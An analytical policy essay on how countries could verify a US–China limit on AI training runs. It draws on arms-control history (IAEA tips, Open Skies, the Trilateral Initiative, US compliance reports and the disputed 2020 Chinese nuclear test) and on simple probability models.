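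In their study of nuclear weapons, Carnegie and Carson found that member states shared more intelligence with the IAEA after it became better at protecting secrets, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The link between secrecy and sharing is plausible, but the fall in undeclared facilities is weaker evidence because any such count omits facilities that nobody has found.

Better protection of secrets could also make the imbalance worse. Suppose A at first hands over only half its tips, so the inspectorate confirms 36% of B's violations. Once A trusts the inspectorate to protect its secrets, it hands over all its tips, and the figure doubles to 72%. If B was already sharing everything it had, the inspectorate still confirms only 27% of A's violations. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that governments gain subtle leverage from supplying secret information, and that this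 secrecy conflicts with the openness expected of international organisations.

Governments sometimes keep quiet about violations even when no source is at risk. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken the rules, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. Governments that want to uphold the rules may therefore publicise only some of the violations they know about. A less informed state that relied on its rival's disclosures could not tell what was missing.

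An inspectorate can accept tips despite these problems. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, acknowledges that sharing intelligence creates risks for both the intelligence agencies and the inspectorate, but considers it critical to effective verification. The need for tips is clearest for secret data centres. The inspectorate could still make most of its visits on a fixed schedule, so that the side with more intelligence did not decide where inspectors spent their time. Some draft AI treaties, discussed later, have rules on sharing data.

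### France's satellite agency

Governments have twice tried to pool aerial or satellite images, which are among the least sensitive forms of intelligence. In May 1978, France proposed an international satellite monitoring agency at a special session of the UN General Assembly. France argued in a memorandum that two countries were collecting almost all the relevant information and that the technology should serve everyone.

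The agency would have grown in three stages. It would have started with a centre for analysing images that other countries supplied, then built ground stations to receive data directly from those countries' satellites, and eventually acquired its own satellites. France wanted the agency to be able to interpret images from the start, so that it would not have to accept a supplier's reading of them.

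However, if one state had asked the agency to investigate another, the agency would have needed the second state's consent. This restriction was odd, because the United States and the Soviet Union photographed each other's territory by satellite without asking for consent. The Security Council could also have ordered an investigation, but any permanent member could have vetoed it.

Austria gave the best argument for the proposal in its reply to the United Nations. It wrote that nuclear weapons threatened every country, but almost none could observe them. It also thought that independent analysts might prevent a war started by mistake, since a government in a crisis could expect the worst of its opponent and so misread its own images.

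The United States called the agency "neither feasible nor desirable". It did not expect states to accept votes on matters close to their national security, and it thought deciding by consensus would quickly lead to paralysis. If the agency judged compliance differently from governments with better information, the public might lose confidence in verification. Giving the agency its own satellites might cost as much as the entire UN budget. But without them the agency would depend on images selected by individual states, and releasing those images could expose what the states' satellites could do and make cheating easier.

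The point about selected images was sound and applies to any inspectorate that relies on tips. The American government also had an interest in the outcome, since the agency would have ended an advantage that the United States shared with Moscow. In 1979 a UN expert group preferred the French plan's gradual approach and considered it technically feasible. The group's report estimated that identifying most types of weapon required images showing details about half a metre across. Only a few countries could take such images.

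Support was broad but came mostly from countries without such satellites. *Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987) recounts that the General Assembly voted 121 to 0 in 1978 to study the idea, with 18 abstentions, including the United States and the Soviet bloc. In 1982, when the Assembly asked for practical arrangements, the Soviet Union and eight other countries voted against and the United States abstained again, and the agency was never created.

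Commercial satellites later did part of its job. Companies now sell images as sharp as those that only a few governments could take in 1979, and the IAEA bought some to investigate the Syrian reactor. Such images have made it easier for less informed governments to find large data centres.

### The Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty went further, because governments put it into practice. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union open their territory to each other's aircraft. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called the proposal a "bald espionage plot", according to Dorn. In 1992 NATO members and former members of the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty based on the same idea, and it took effect in 2002.

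Members could fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory a set number of times a year. The treaty limited the resolution of the images, and the host could examine the aircraft and its cameras before each flight. Any member could obtain copies of the images from any flight. A country with no satellites could therefore study Russian bases in pictures it knew to be genuine, even if another member had taken them.

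The United States withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. It accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and of misusing the images it collected. European allies shared some of these complaints but wanted to keep the treaty. Unequal intelligence helps explain the disagreement, since American satellites could take better pictures than the treaty allowed from aircraft, while many European governments had no comparable source.

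Russia left in December 2021, after failing to get the guarantees it wanted from the remaining members that they would not pass images of Russia to Washington. If Russia had stayed, the United States might have continued to see those images through its allies, while Russia could no longer fly over American territory. Sharing images with every member was meant to reduce inequality, but it could have increased it once one power left.

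The other members kept the treaty, but it no longer covered the two largest military powers. An AI inspectorate could lose its most important members in the same way. The better-informed government would lose less by leaving, because it could still rely on its own intelligence, while the less informed government would lose most of its information about its rival.

### When letting inspectors in is dangerous

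Even reliable evidence might not be enough for the less informed side to accept limits, because it would have to admit inspectors too. Coe and Vaynman model an agreement in which one state might secretly build weapons and another monitors it. If the discount on future gains is left out, the first state has no reason to cheat as long as

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ (*λ* × *G*) − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the rival notices an attempt. *S* is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, *G* is the gain from succeeding rather than being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, either because the rival notices the attempt or because success reveals it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus the cost of trying.

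With *λ* = 0.2, *S* = 10, *G* = 30 and *k* = 1, again invented values, the condition becomes 2 + 8*τ* ≥ 5, so the other side has to notice at least 37.5% of attempts. In the earlier example, A's own intelligence easily meets this standard, but B's does not. An inspectorate that only judged tips would leave B's detection rate too low, at 27%, while routine inspection would raise it to 65%.

Coe and Vaynman also find an upper limit on monitoring, which comes from what they call the transparency–security trade-off. Inspections can reveal military secrets as well as violations, and if they reveal too much, the monitoring side may prefer to use what it has learned rather than keep the agreement. A state will therefore accept only as much openness as it thinks is safe. If its rival needs more than that to detect cheating, no agreement is possible.

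Admitting inspectors is usually riskier for a closed state, which has more left to hide. A country with a free press and privately owned factories reveals little more by letting them in, but one whose military runs the relevant sites may also expose its other weapons, corruption or signs of dissent. So a state that is short of intelligence about its rival may also have good reasons to refuse inspectors if it is the more closed of the two.

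Iraq under Saddam Hussein was an extreme case. Inspectors wanted to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide a weapons programme, but he also slept in them. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected him personally. The United States was trying to overthrow him, so anything inspectors learned about his security could have got him killed. Coe and Vaynman argue that senior American officials mistook his resistance for proof that he still had weapons to hide. A government that knows less about its rival could more easily make a similar mistake.

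Inspections can also expose weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed them partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen. A government that had fallen behind in AI might oppose them for the same reason, particularly if it thought its rival would respond by leaving the agreement and racing ahead.

Harack and colleagues consider the trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Among other practices, they recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors looking for a training run would not also see a military command centre.

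An inspectorate could in theory remove the problem by telling the rival only whether the inspected country had complied. But Coe and Vaynman note that both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret. Unequal intelligence makes the inspectorate harder to trust, because the government with the better spies is also more likely to have spies among the inspectors, as the United States did in Iraq.

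### What two rivals can do without an inspectorate

Two rivals can reduce an intelligence gap themselves by banning concealment, exchanging data and giving each other equal numbers of inspections. All three measures apply the same rules to both sides but may help one more than the other.

A ban on concealment gives each side the same right to an unobstructed view. The government with better satellites gains more from the ban, but the less informed side also benefits. The Soviet Union, for example, used the ban in SALT I to object to the shelters over American missile silos.

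Data exchange does more for the less informed side, B, because each government has to describe its own activities. If both countries declared their data centres, chips and large training runs, B would learn much about A that B's spies had missed. But A could check B's declarations much better than B could check A's, so A would have less reason than B to fear being caught lying.

Equal inspection quotas, like those in New START, have a similar weakness. In the earlier example, with ten inspections of 50 declared sites, B would have a 20% chance of finding a single violation if it had no idea where to look and chose sites at random. If A's intelligence had narrowed the possibilities to 20 sites, A's chance would be 50%. B would need 25 inspections to match that. Negotiators could agree on unequal quotas, but A's government would have trouble explaining at home why its rival got more than twice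 as many inspections.

Coe and Vaynman describe a better way to limit what inspectors learn, which American and Soviet negotiators found during the INF talks. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. It later proposed continuous monitoring at only one factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders also reconsidered the risk, concluding that their generals were resisting inspections more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength. An AI agreement would need technology similar to that sensor, such as the codes proposed for checking training runs.

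Routine access matters more than who employs the inspectors. If A and B sent their own inspectors to each other's data centres and each team caught half of the violations there, the results would be 90% and 65%, the same as with an inspectorate.

An inspectorate does better than bilateral inspection when the two countries' teams differ in skill. Suppose that A's inspectors catch 60% of violations and B's only 30%. With each country's own intelligence added, A would catch 92% of B's violations and B would catch 51% of A's. The gap is 41 points, compared with 25 for an inspectorate whose staff are equally good in both countries. But 51% is still above the 37.5% needed to deter cheating in the earlier calculation. B can know less about A than A knows about B and still deter A from cheating, as long as it can detect enough violations.

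## What other countries need in order to trust the result

An agreement that lets the United States and China each detect enough of the other's violations could still leave other countries unable to tell whether either had complied. Suppose the two announced, a year into a limit on AI training, that both had kept it. The Indonesian government would know only that neither had chosen to accuse the other publicly.

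Other countries might want to be told the result, to see the evidence for it, or to have a right to raise a complaint. A government that is told only the result has to trust whoever reports it. Seeing the evidence lets a government check the report, if it has specialists who understand AI training. A right to complain lets a government act when the US and China won't, but the government first needs grounds for suspicion.

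| Arrangement | Who learns the result? | Who sees the evidence? | Who can raise a complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party commission, as under SALT I | The two parties, and anyone they tell | The two parties | The two parties |
| Treaty on conventional forces in Europe | All members | All members, who exchange data and can inspect | Any member, but decisions need consensus |
| IAEA | The Board, and other states when the agency publishes its findings | The staff, and the Board when they show it | Any member can send a tip, but the agency decides whether to pursue it |
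| Nuclear test ban treaty, not yet in force | All members | All members, who can use the stored data | Any member can request an inspection, which needs 30 of 51 votes |

The US and China could easily improve on the first row by publishing their inspection reports, but they would choose what to publish. Members of a multilateral inspectorate get more information, though a country that didn't join would still depend on what the inspectorate made public.

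### What silence between rivals tells an outsider

If neither rival accuses the other, an outsider might take this as a sign that both are complying, since each has a motive to expose the other. The strength of that sign depends on how likely a rival would be to expose a violation. Suppose the Indonesian government starts out 80% confident that both powers comply, and thinks that a violation would come to light with probability *p*. If nobody makes false accusations, a year of silence should raise its confidence to

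0.8 ÷ [0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − *p*)].

The result is 98% if *p* is 0.9, but 83%, barely more than before, if *p* is 0.2. A violation comes to light only if a rival notices it and chooses to say so, and a rival might not do so for several reasons.

The United States and China might both benefit from the same violation. Suppose companies in both countries want to split long training runs in two, like the company in the earlier example. Officials could privately agree to count the parts as separate runs. Both countries would then train past the limit without breaking the rule as their governments interpret it. The Soviet Union and the United States settled the Kamchatka radar dispute in a similar way, by agreeing on what counted as a test range. Their interpretation was probably reasonable, but no other country could have objected if it had been unreasonable.

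Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, suggests that the US and Chinese governments might jointly resist attempts to limit how governments use AI, for example in facial recognition. He also doubts that either will give up AI tools for cyberattacks or for recruiting spies, however threatening it finds them when others have them.

A government might also drop a complaint in return for a favour. Because the AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations, American officials could easily end up weighing a complaint about a suspicious training run against a tariff cut.

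The limit itself might be unfair to other countries, and verifying that both powers kept it would not make it fair. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967. The treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred all other members from acquiring any, and India refused to sign it. A limit on AI training could have a similar effect. MIRI's draft would ban large new training runs but let people keep using existing models. A Brazilian company then couldn't train a model as large as the ones American and Chinese companies already had. MIRI wants the limit for safety, but Brazil would still fall behind.

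### When rivalry protects everyone else

*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, a 2026 opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, suggests that competition for markets may limit collusion between the United States and China. This seems right when only one side cheats. If China secretly trained a much better model, the United States would lose ground and would have a strong reason to expose the violation.

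The protection fails when both countries cheat to about the same extent, because neither falls behind the other and both move further ahead of everyone else. It also fails if the rival has not noticed the violation, fears losing its intelligence source by reporting it, or has something of its own that the accused could expose in return.

An inspectorate does not remove the risk, because the two powers could use their combined influence to block an investigation. Under the test ban treaty's rule, they could do so if only 22 of the 51 council members voted against a request or abstained, whereas under the chemical weapons rule, three-quarters of the council would have to vote against it. The chemical weapons rule might let either rival harass the other, but it looks better to a country worried about both.

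### Why the two powers need the others

Other countries could undo the agreement by continuing to develop AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years". They add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from today's most advanced models to superintelligence, so these are estimates of how long the lead would last, not of when the danger would arrive.

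Catching up would also get cheaper as training methods improved. American and Chinese companies might rent chips in a third country and train there before foreign competitors caught up. That country's government would need a reason to stop them.

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the two powers to attract nearly every other state. It could offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions if those incentives failed. They think it could also suppress AI development in any country that still refused to join. This is plausible for a small country that imports all its chips, but less so for the Netherlands, where ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, or for any large economy with its own AI developers. Sanctions also work better when other governments help enforce them, and those governments will want to know that any accusation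 behind them is true.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement for MIRI would begin with only the United States and China on its governing council. They prefer a small council because it can change the rules quickly, and they would allow more members later.

### What other governments have asked for

Other governments have talked mostly about international control of AI in general, and much less about a US–China deal. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, a year before the two countries set up their dialogue, the French delegate said that AI must promote peace and the common good, according to the United Nations. The UN launched its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance the same week, though not every country supported it, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* noted. When the UN dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, participants discussed the widening gap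 between the two AI superpowers and everyone else, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

Other countries made their clearest request on 21 September 2026, two days before Xi's state visit began, when President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

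The leaders asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes the text. The leaders also wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents, independent evaluators to get enough access to advanced models, and countries in every region to have the expertise to judge them. Together these requests cover most of what a third state might want. Without the expertise, most governments could do little with the evidence.

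The Call commits its signatories to little. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the leaders wanted binding safety measures, but they asked UN members only to "explore" a new institution and did not say what its thresholds should be. The original signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan or South Korea, several of which have substantial AI industries. The Call is therefore weak evidence that the countries most able to overtake a halted United States and China would accept inspectors.

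The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the Call. He had also urged Washington and Beijing to talk, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), so he evidently did not see the two efforts as alternatives. China took a similar position after the summit. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wanted the UN to have a central role.

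The Tribune article is more critical, though it gives its author's opinion, not the Indian government's. It argues that the incident channel "does nothing to verify, standardise or include", and that a dialogue about stability could become an effort to set rules for everyone. It advises India to press for its own definition of an "incident" before the US and China settle on one.

Countries may also find it hard to stay independent enough to judge a dispute. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an August article in China's Global Times, relayed a Reuters report about a draft State Department letter that would tell dozens of countries they could not belong to the American-led AI coalition if they also joined China's AI framework. If Washington sends the letter and countries comply, an AI inspectorate's council could consist of two blocs, and its votes would not reassure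 countries outside them.

### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States and Russia once worked with the IAEA on ways to give other countries evidence about nuclear material that neither could show them. At the end of the Cold War, both had more plutonium and highly enriched uranium than they wanted for weapons. They had promised under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate towards disarmament, and members without nuclear weapons had an interest in seeing them keep that promise.

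Existing inspections were inadequate. In 1993 the United States put ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium under IAEA safeguards, but it could withdraw the material at will. Much of the other surplus was still in weapon parts, which would have revealed design secrets to an inspector. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help others acquire nuclear weapons, so they could not let IAEA inspectors measure everything. Converting the parts into unclassified material first could have taken decades.

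The Trilateral Initiative began in 1996, after Russia proposed it (Mayhew, *Verification Is Possible*, 2021). Its purpose was to "promote international confidence" that surplus fissile material would never return to weapons (IAEA, 2001). *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014) counts 98 joint events held over six years by experts from the United States, Russia and the IAEA.

They first had to decide how much to verify. *The Trilateral Initiative*, a 2008 article by Shea, the official who ran the IAEA's side of the project, describes the options. The least ambitious was to inspect only unclassified material, and the most ambitious was to follow warheads from the moment they came off their missiles. The experts chose to accept classified material without trying to prove that it had come from a warhead.

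### Red lights and green lights

Every measurement method the experts considered could have revealed weapon secrets if inspectors had seen the raw readings. They therefore designed a machine that would take sensitive readings and show only whether the material passed or failed. It worked in four steps:

1. The host's staff put a closed container into the machine, and the inspectors never see what is inside.
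2. A detector measures the gamma rays. Different isotopes of plutonium emit gamma rays of different energies, so the readings show whether plutonium is present and in what mix.
3. A second detector counts neutrons, and a computer combines the count with the gamma-ray readings to work out the mass.
4. The computer compares the results with agreed thresholds and turns on a green or red light for each.

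*Testing the AVNG* gives the thresholds for a machine built at Sarov, a Russian weapons laboratory. One light showed whether plutonium was present, another whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and a third whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons plutonium. A container with 4 kilograms at a ratio of 0.06 and one with 3 kilograms at 0.05 would both get three green lights, so the inspectors could not learn the exact mass or ratio.

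A dishonest host could wire such a machine to show green every time, so the IAEA would get plutonium samples made to pass or fail each test (Shea 2001, *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*). The Sarov machine could also run in an open mode that showed all its readings when the material was not secret. When American scientists demonstrated similar equipment to Russian visitors, they let the visitors pick a sample for remeasurement. They also showed that the machine shut down if anyone tried to get past the barrier around the data (*The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*).

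Inspectors also had to know how many containers to check. The experts assumed that a country that secretly took back about 1% of its monitored material might be preparing a strategic change. Suppose a store has 1,000 containers and the owner has replaced ten with fakes. By the formula for random inspections used earlier, inspectors who measured 205 containers would have a 90% chance of finding at least one fake. In a store with 10,000 containers and 100 fakes, they would need to measure 227, so checking the larger store would take only slightly more work.

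Each country decided which plutonium to submit. Even with a perfect machine, other governments could have learned that this surplus stayed out of weapons, but not how much plutonium remained in weapons. Checks on declared AI training runs would likewise miss secret ones.

### What the three parties never finished

By November 2001, according to Shea, Russia and the United States were close to settling a model verification agreement that would have stopped them from withdrawing submitted material except under agreed conditions. The parties had also essentially agreed on how inspections would start at a storage site in each country. But each government still had to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, and neither did, as VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014) records.

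They had also not settled who would pay, although one unofficial estimate put the cost at only $10 million a year. They had not agreed on how hard plutonium had to be to recover before inspections could stop. In parallel talks, American experts favoured mixing it into glass with highly radioactive waste, while Russian experts thought the mixing could be reversed too easily.

The most difficult problem was trust in the machine, which the experts called authentication. The host had to be sure that the machine would not reveal secrets, and the IAEA had to be sure that it would not give false results. If the agency supplied the machine, the host would examine it by secret methods and might never give it back. If the host supplied it, the agency could not use its normal checks. The three parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended before they had finished.

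On 16 September 2002 the American energy secretary, the Russian atomic energy minister and the head of the IAEA declared the task "fulfilled" and told their experts to start discussing further cooperation "without delay", according to the joint statement in Disarmament Diplomacy's *HEU Removed from Serbia as Nuclear Terrorism Fears Remain High* (2002). Mayhew reports that no three-way meeting followed.

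Shea and Mayhew both blame politics. President George W. Bush's administration did not support the disarmament programme that Non-Proliferation Treaty members adopted in 2000, which included the initiative, and President Vladimir Putin's government was less keen than its predecessor. Mayhew adds that the project was easy to abandon because it was formally only a feasibility study.

Meanwhile, a bilateral deal had drawn away some of the attention. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. A different American team negotiated the deal, and the IAEA first heard of it when the talks were almost over. The two countries could evidently satisfy each other without the agency, and once they had, they had less reason to finish a system meant mainly for other countries.

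Politics may be only part of the explanation. The working group reported in 2002 that it had found no technical problem that would prevent inspections. Yet Shea had called authentication the IAEA's "most challenging" task in 2001, and he still described it as unresolved in 2014. The experts had shown how to measure secret material without revealing it, but not that an outsider could trust the measurement.

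American and Russian scientists kept working after the initiative ended in 2002, and in June 2009 they demonstrated the Sarov machine to an audience that *AVNG system demonstration* describes as American and Russian. Mayhew notes that the IAEA would still have to authenticate the machine before using it, so the two rivals had seen it demonstrated before the agency it was meant for could use it.

An AI agreement could easily repeat this. Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre, which the United States and China would build and inspect together, might satisfy both of them, but a third country such as Indonesia would still have to trust that they had not rigged it jointly. An inspectorate's engineers could help if they took part in the design from the start, as IAEA staff did in the Trilateral Initiative. A team from American and Russian laboratories and the IAEA wrote *Attribute Verification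 Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001).

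## Public compliance reports by one government

A government can publish a compliance report, which gives its own judgement of whether other countries are keeping their agreements. It doesn't need an inspectorate or its rival's consent to do this. If the United States and China checked each other's AI training in private, such a report might be the only account that other governments, such as Indonesia's or Brazil's, ever saw. They would learn the result and perhaps some of the evidence, but gain no right to investigate.

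The government that writes a compliance report is also a party to the dispute, so its accusations may be biased. The United States has published such reports since the 1980s, and later events have tested some of its accusations.

### How the American report works

American law requires the President to send Congress a compliance report by 15 April each year. Under the U.S. Code's *Annual report to Congress* provision, the Secretary of State prepares it with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence, and must consult the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Another part of the law, reproduced by FindLaw, calls for the Director to send a separate assessment to committees of Congress.

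The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) explains how officials reach their findings. Intelligence agencies supply most of the facts, and the department's arms control bureau compares them with the wording of each agreement. The report uses different terms for treaties and for political promises, which do not bind a state in law:

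| What the United States has concluded | Legally binding treaty | Political commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The state broke it | Violation, or non-compliance | Non-adherence |
| The state may have broken it, but the facts or the law remain uncertain | Compliance concern | Adherence concern |

The report can also partly clear a country. The 2025 edition found that the evidence did not support a conclusion that Burma had violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024, though Burma's secrecy about earlier nuclear work still worried American officials.

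The public text has secret and top secret annexes, which can contain whole findings as well as the evidence for them. A reader abroad therefore cannot assume that the US government suspects nothing just because the public version doesn't mention a suspicion.

The April 2025 edition was still the most recent in February 2026, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. The report raises a compliance concern about Chinese military research on toxins. It also says that China had a biological weapons programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, and that the United States cannot tell whether China got rid of it. Some claims are specific enough to investigate, such as that past production took place at two facilities, in Beijing and Lingbao, and that China has never mentioned them in its yearly declarations to other treaty members.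 The report gives no evidence for other claims, such as that China can probably use public AI tools to advance work relevant to biological weapons.

The 2025 edition had only a few lines about China and nuclear testing. It identified no new problem but said the United States remained concerned, partly because China disclosed so little about its test site.

### The charges of January 1984

The American report grew out of one that President Ronald Reagan sent to Congress in January 1984, at Congress's request. The 1984 report accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. It also said the Soviet Union had almost certainly broken the ABM Treaty by building the radar near Krasnoyarsk, and that Soviet nuclear tests had probably exceeded an agreed limit on their size. Later that month, Moscow published its own charges, including that new American radars broke the ABM Treaty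 and that the missiles the United States was deploying in Western Europe circumvented SALT II. Both governments were now publicizing the kind of accusations that their consultative commission had handled privately.

Congress passed a law in 1985 requiring annual reports on Soviet compliance and repealed it in 1993, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The current compliance report also covers other countries.

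Some of the 1984 accusations proved correct. The Soviet foreign minister admitted in 1989 that the radar violated the treaty, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin confirmed that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme. The report also accused the Soviet Union of involvement in toxin attacks in Southeast Asia, but many scientists came to think that the "yellow rain" witnesses described there was bee droppings. A government reading the report in 1984 would have had trouble telling which accusations were sound.

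It might have been tempted to treat the American and Soviet lists as cancelling each other out. That would be a mistake, because an accusation is informative to the extent that its author would not have made it against an innocent state. Suppose the Indonesian government thinks there is a 20% chance that China has broken an AI limit, and then reads an American report accusing it. If the United States would accuse a guilty China with probability *v* and an innocent one with probability *f*, Indonesia's estimate should rise to

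0.2*v* ÷ (0.2*v* + 0.8*f*).

With *v* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the result is 69%. If *f* is 0.6, because American officials often accuse China on weak evidence, the result is only 27%. A counter-charge that Beijing would make whatever the United States had done has *v* equal to *f*, and should leave Indonesia's opinion of the United States where it was. (These probabilities are invented, and a real government could only guess at them.)

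Two opposing lists are most useful where they agree on the facts. The 2025 American report acknowledges that in 2023 the United States stopped sending Russia data and notifications under New START, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and withheld measurements from missile launches. It calls these steps lawful responses to Russian violations. Russia could list the same steps as American violations. Lawyers in other governments could then judge whether the steps were legal without needing spies to find out whether they had happened.

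### Whether China tested a nuclear weapon in June 2020

The dispute over Chinese nuclear testing is a better guide to what outsiders can learn, because an international organisation had its own measurements. The nuclear test ban treaty prohibits any explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. China and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and both had said they would not test.

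American claims about China grew stronger over several years. The August 2019 compliance report said China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018 (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). This did not accuse China of a violation, because the treaty allows experiments that produce no such chain reaction.

The State Department published a summary of the next edition, which covered 2019, on 15 April 2020 (Kimball 2020, *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*). It raised concerns about Lop Nur, China's test site in the western desert. According to the summary, China was digging extensively there, might be preparing to use the site all year, and had chambers for containing explosions. The summary also said that China had often blocked data from its monitoring stations. A Chinese spokesman replied the next day that China remained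 committed to the treaty.

Digging and containment chambers are consistent with both banned tests and permitted experiments. The claim about blocked data was easier to check, because the organisation receiving the data would know when it stopped arriving. The Japan Times (2020) complained that ordinary readers could see only the summary. When the fuller public version came out, the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* still found little evidence in it.

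On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno made the much stronger claim in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. The full text of his statement is in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). DiNanno also said China had prepared for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons", but did not make clear whether the June 2020 test was that large. He offered no evidence, although a former senior American official told CNN that information about the test had been declassified (Hansler and Atwood, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, 2026).

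The test ban organisation responded the same day. Its head, Robert Floyd, said its sensors had detected no event on 22 June 2020 "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. But according to the same statement (CTBTO, 2026), the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. A smaller test might therefore have gone unidentified.

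China quoted only the first part of Floyd's statement. In *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), Ambassador Li Song argued that the statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless. The statement does not demonstrate this, because the alleged test could have been below the limit.

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, added details that outsiders could check. A station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor, and he said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The station belongs to the test ban organisation's network.

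Floyd then said in a second statement that the CTBTO had recorded two very small events in the area, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 that morning, Universal Time. He said both were far below the 500-tonne level and that nobody could confidently assess their cause "with this data alone". The coordinates he gave are about 60 kilometres apart, but locations for such weak tremors can be imprecise. Yeaw had described a single explosion, which might have been one of the two events.

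NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, detected a signal at the same time. Liang reports that the signal's pattern could fit an explosion, but NORSAR warned that earthquakes can look similar when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR said it "cannot confirm or refute" the accusation and could not determine the exact location.

DiNanno explained the weak signal by accusing China of decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Liang cites an American scientific study that found decoupling in rock could reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. A test of 300 tonnes would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes. This makes a hidden test possible, but it also makes the accusation hard to disprove, because a muffled bomb and a small earthquake would both produce a faint signal.

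The Americans' stated confidence also changed. DiNanno had said flatly that China conducted a test. On 23 February Yeaw called the event "a probable explosion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He may have been describing only the seismic evidence. DiNanno had also claimed to know why the Chinese military hid its tests. Seismic data could not show that, so the government may also have had secret sources, which other countries could not judge.

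Later work did not settle the question. International Business Times UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* reported that a study of satellite pictures by the Center for Strategic and International Studies neither supported nor disproved the accusation. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, re-examined that day's seismic recordings by comparing the shapes of their waves. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from SWP in Berlin, argued that China has strong reasons to want more test data because it has tested so little. China would have that motive whether or not it had carried out a secret test, so the motive does not show that it did.

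The United States also had a motive for accusing China. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with others. In August 2026, Yeaw said suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations to resume testing, according to *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026). Beijing had called the accusation a pretext from the start. The accusation could be true even if it was a pretext, but other governments had good reason to ask for more than an official's word.

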